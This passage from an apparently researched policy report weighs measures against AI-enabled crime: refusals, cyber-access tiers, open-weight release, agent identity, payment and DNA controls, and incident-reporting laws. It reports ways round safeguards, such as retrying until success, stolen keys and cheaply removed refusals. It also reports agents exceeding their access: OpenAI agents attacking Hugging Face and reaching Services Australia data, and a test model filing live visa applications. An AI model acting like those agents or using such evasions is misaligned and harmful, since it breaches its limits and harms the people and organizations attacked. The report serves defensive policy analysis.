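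A staggered rollout would supply the comparison group that the court studies lacked. Suppose a company releases an agent in one region a year before another, and over that year fraud reports rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in the first region and from 1,000 to 1,200 in the second. The agent's estimated effect is 100 additional reports, if the regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Baden-Württemberg plans to test its AI assistant in only some social courts in 2027, which could provide a similar comparison for a response to the flooding of courts. Measures of exposure to agents would also help. Stein's method of tracking public agent tools was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who wanted early notice of agents that move money.

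Researchers can learn more from the few events that do occur if they make predictions in advance. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that the first major attack will involve an open-weight model, and a rival theory gives 30%. If the attack does involve one, that single case would multiply the odds in favor of the first theory over the second by about 2.7. The Belfer Center has published nine predictions of this kind in its pre-mortem.

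## Which measures limit harm, and what they cost

Governments and companies have to choose protective measures long before anyone can reliably count AI-enabled crimes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts these measures by where they interrupt the path from an AI system to the harm it causes. If a gang uses an agent to extort money from a hospital, for example, that path has five steps: a company develops the model, the gang gets access to it, the gang uses it, the agent gets into the hospital's records, and the hospital has to cancel operations.

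Measures at the first two points change what AI systems can do or who can get them. The later measures, which the paper calls adaptation, reduce harm without changing either. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier, defense lowers its chance of success, and remedy limits the damage afterward. These correspond roughly to the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity, so their effects multiply. If three measures each cut a different factor by 30%, about 34% of the expected harm remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), provided that none of them weakens the others.

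### Refusals, bans and identity checks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous prompts and replies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cyber work because defenders and criminals use the same skills. Security professionals can apply for wider access in three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analyzing malicious software, and Red Team Access adds authorized simulated attacks. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

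Anthropic tested its access tiers on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access, but four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, so Red Team Access removed practically all the protection. The test is good evidence that the safeguards stop plain requests, but weaker evidence that they stop criminals who disguise a request as routine work. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the test.

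A safeguard that blocks most attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the company closes the account after a failed attempt with probability *b*. The chance that the user succeeds before losing the account is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

At *p* = 0.08, the success rate under Defense Access, a criminal has a 47% chance of succeeding before being banned if the company closes one account in ten after each failure, and a 15% chance if it closes half. Bans need identity checks to work, because a criminal who can open a new account after each ban can start again.

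Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organizations for their business registration number. Most customers in the program must also let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. Identity checks don't stop a thief who uses a verified customer's key, as criminals did in 2026, so organizations in the program must replace their keys at least every seven days.

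Much of the burden falls on honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Such refusals are hard to avoid when few requests are malicious. If criminals send 100 of every 100,000 security questions, and a filter blocks 95% of criminal requests and 5% of honest ones, it stops 95 criminal requests and 4,995 honest ones. Verification lets a company relax the filter for users it has checked, and OpenAI has introduced similar checks and tiers. But Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes be blocked.

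Tiered access can also exclude the organizations that need it most. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which most businesses in the British survey cited by Murphy and Stone did not use. From December 15, 2026, the program will require a phishing-resistant form. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access.

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of its Mythos models' cyber abilities. It therefore gave only selected organizations access to those abilities.

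### The argument over open-weight release

None of these safeguards restricts a downloaded model. The classifiers run on the developer's computers, and someone running a copy at home has no account for the developer to close and doesn't have to show ID. The downloaded model does keep its trained refusals, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites research in which small teams removed them cheaply. A leak has the same effect as a release, and Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers who asked.

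Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. But a model that knows little virology is less useful to a student or a doctor studying an outbreak, as well as to a terrorist.

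There are good reasons to release models openly. Outside researchers can examine them, and small firms can adapt them without asking a large company's permission. Openness also spreads decisions about AI among more people and weakens the market power of a few developers. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. A security tester can use an open model when a commercial one refuses a request.

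The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. People have already used open models to make fake sexual images of real people and sexual abuse material involving children. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The Singapore report says models now outperform experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse.

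The two sides disagree most about how much one more release adds to the models that people can already download. If a developer holds back a model and a rival releases an equally capable one four months later, society avoids four months of added harm and loses four months of benefits. Voluntary restraint can also easily fail. If ten developers could each release such a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it. A law in one country doesn't stop developers in other countries from publishing models, and Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models.

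A general ban would therefore burden honest users heavily and might delay misuse by only a few months. Delaying a particular model's release is easier to justify if the model is clearly ahead of every downloadable model in a dangerous skill and defenders need longer than usual to prepare, as they do for biological threats. Developers can test for such a skill before release by deliberately retraining the model for harm and measuring what it can then do. The Singapore report lists better tests of this kind as a research priority.

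### Tying agents to people

Safeguards inside an agent do not help strangers who have to deal with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agent. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links an agent's actions to them, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A certificate is a checkable claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID is a unique number for one running copy of an agent, and it can carry that copy's certificates and the verified identity of the person or company.

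Binding addresses abuses in which one person poses as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to play generated songs. Platforms could use binding to limit how many personas one person runs, and a public office could use it to limit requests per person.

The evidence for these proposals is still thin because few organizations have adopted even the simple version. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five employees' agents share a key and one deletes a customer's files, the log can't show whose agent did it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two other reasons an action may not be traceable to a person. An agent may serve several people without recording who requested each task, or the organization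 may never have linked the agent to a responsible person. Mature standards can close all these gaps, so the main obstacle inside firms is the effort of using them.

Criminals won't volunteer to identify their agents to strangers, so a website would have to turn away agents without an ID. But an agent that uses the ordinary pages can pass for a person, and the puzzles meant to tell the two apart are unreliable. Chan and colleagues suggest separate agent channels, which agents would prefer because they are faster or allow more requests. In an emergency, a service could close the agent channel and stay open to people, avoiding some of the disruption of a circuit breaker that stops everything. Chan and colleagues think the chance to establish such channels may not last, because agents are getting better at using pages built for people.

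Certificates can also mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Attackers can steal IDs, and leaked activity logs would show them which agents handle valuable accounts.

The strongest objection to binding agents to real people is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to voice unusual ideas. They answer that an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without making the name public. A trusted intermediary would keep the name and reveal it when, for example, a court requires it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) works out a similar scheme for China's national identity system, arguing that someone can observe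 everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. How well this protects a dissident depends on whether the courts that can order the name revealed are independent of the government. Services should therefore ask for binding where an agent moves money or signs contracts, but not where it only reads or comments.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need to hold agents themselves accountable, as well as identify the people behind them, because agents will pursue goals in ways their owners can't predict. That may matter for future agents, but in the crimes documented so far, the operators' intentions were clear and the police didn't know who they were.

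### Payments, chemicals and DNA

Controls on money and materials don't depend on a model's safeguards, so they also work against people who use downloaded models. They apply to the steps where agents help least, such as laundering the proceeds of fraud or obtaining materials for a weapon.

Banks can hold a suspicious transfer until someone checks it, which also gives the sender time to cancel a payment that otherwise couldn't be recalled. These checks also delay honest customers' payments. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its checks catch 80% of the fraud and wrongly flag 0.5% of honest payments. The bank stops 800 frauds and delays about 50,000 honest payments, or about 62 for each fraud stopped. Holding only large first-time payments to new recipients would reduce the delays but let small frauds through, which matters more now that agents make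 small frauds profitable. Criminals also move money through cryptocurrency and offshore services, where no bank can stop it.

Controls on chemical sales can reduce both how often bombings are attempted and how often attempts succeed. The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors restricts sales of certain chemicals to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Most of the burden falls on hobbyists and shopkeepers. An AI agent ordering online gives a seller fewer cues than a nervous customer at a counter, so checks on who is buying become more important. These controls don't prevent attacks with knives or vehicles.

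Firms that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Nearly all of them need to do this for it to work, because if nine of ten suppliers screen, a determined buyer can still order from the tenth. Voluntary screening therefore does much less against such a buyer than its coverage suggests, which supports the Singapore report's call for screening worldwide. The suppliers pay for the checks, and vaccine researchers, who may need some of the same sequences, wait longer. Attacks with engineered pathogens are too rare for anyone to show that screening has prevented one.

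### Early access and help for weak defenders

Developers can use the adaptation buffer by giving defenders a strong model before the public gets it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that maintain important software. By July its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or of high severity.

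Repairs are not keeping up with the discovery of flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws, or about 7%. The true share of flaws fixed may differ, because the data come from 33 partner organizations that sorted their findings in different ways, and one patch can fix several flaws. Still, when Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a program to support defenders, it accepted that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Slow repairs cancel much of the benefit of finding flaws, and they leave lists of unfixed flaws that attackers have reason to steal. Early access therefore does the most good for organizations with engineers free to make repairs, which the small clinic does not have.

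Companies have started to subsidize weaker defenders. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its security models, training and technical help in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and wants organizations to use it within six months. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and volunteer software projects. Anthropic offers free scans for open-source projects, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits.

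OpenAI's credits are aimed at the right organizations, but they cost the company less than their face value because they pay for its own product. Recipients still need people to check each finding and install the fix, and they may have to pay full price later. Credits also don't replace a hospital's 20-year-old equipment. OpenAI reports that utilities used earlier credits to test repairs while the water kept running, but it has published no comparison with utilities that got no help. If more organizations apply than OpenAI can serve at once, it could choose the first group at random and compare it with those still waiting.

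### Spare models and spare people

Patches and bans do little when thousands of firms depend on one faulty model. Variety among models helps, but a firm that keeps a second model ready has to pay for another contract and test its work on both. The second supplier is also one more company that attackers can break into. Regulators could start by requiring a second model at firms that many others rely on, such as payment processors. Those firms should test both models on the same difficult cases to check that their mistakes differ.

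Manual fallback limits the severity of a failure by letting people take over. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose staff can handle only 20 of its 1,000 daily applications. Those staff can practice picking out the 20 most urgent. Suppose the lender switches its chatbot off for one working day each quarter. The drill would delay about 1.5% of the year's applications by a day or so, and it would reveal how many cases the staff can still handle and whether any other part of the process depends on the same model. The measure is most likely to fail because managers cancel the drill to avoid the delay.

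Some remedies protect a firm even if nobody else adopts them. Chan and colleagues point out that a way to undo an agent's actions helps the first firm that installs it, whereas agent IDs are useful only if others recognize them. For example, a firm that keeps yesterday's price list can restore it after an agent's error, which limits the wrong prices to one day. Undoing a deal with another company is harder, because that company may already have acted on it.

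### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Most new AI laws that touch on misuse apply to the developers of the largest models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on the National Law Review guide, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Tam's survey of American rules, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

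| Place | Status in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Partly in force | Report serious incidents; duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | Adopted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, register, report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
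| Illinois | Adopted, in force from early 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut | Adopted | Internal channels for reporting risks, and whistleblower protection |
| US federal government | Voluntary | White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a framework for government cybersecurity tests |

California's law aims to produce evidence that later laws can use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that developers design and disclose their own safety practices, while public bodies check their claims. This keeps the rules flexible, but the public bodies need enough expertise and information to check the claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

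The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how much can fall outside these duties. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents during training and testing, and requiring outside investigations of serious cases. Because companies have reason to hide failures that could lead to lawsuits, GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for those that report early and candidly.

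Australia had no deadline for reporting AI incidents when, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia, the government agency that pays benefits, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, which commit it to considering mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting is not yet law. The prime minister has also promised a new AI safety regulator.

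In the United States, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that officials then began designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Companies sometimes report incidents without a legal duty to do so. Anthropic, for example, told the government that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. But companies choose when to make voluntary reports, and those that stay silent are hard to identify.

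Several bills in Congress would make such duties mandatory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could ask a federal judge to stop a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It could not use this power against a model that was used only for thousands of small frauds. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which would spare companies from following several sets of rules but could remove stricter ones.

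These reporting duties don't apply to criminals who download a model, and small developers can stay below the size limits. The limits protect start-ups from compliance costs, but they leave some incidents unreported. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them. A bank or hospital could then report an attack even if no AI company had seen it, but its staff would have to write the report while trying to recover.
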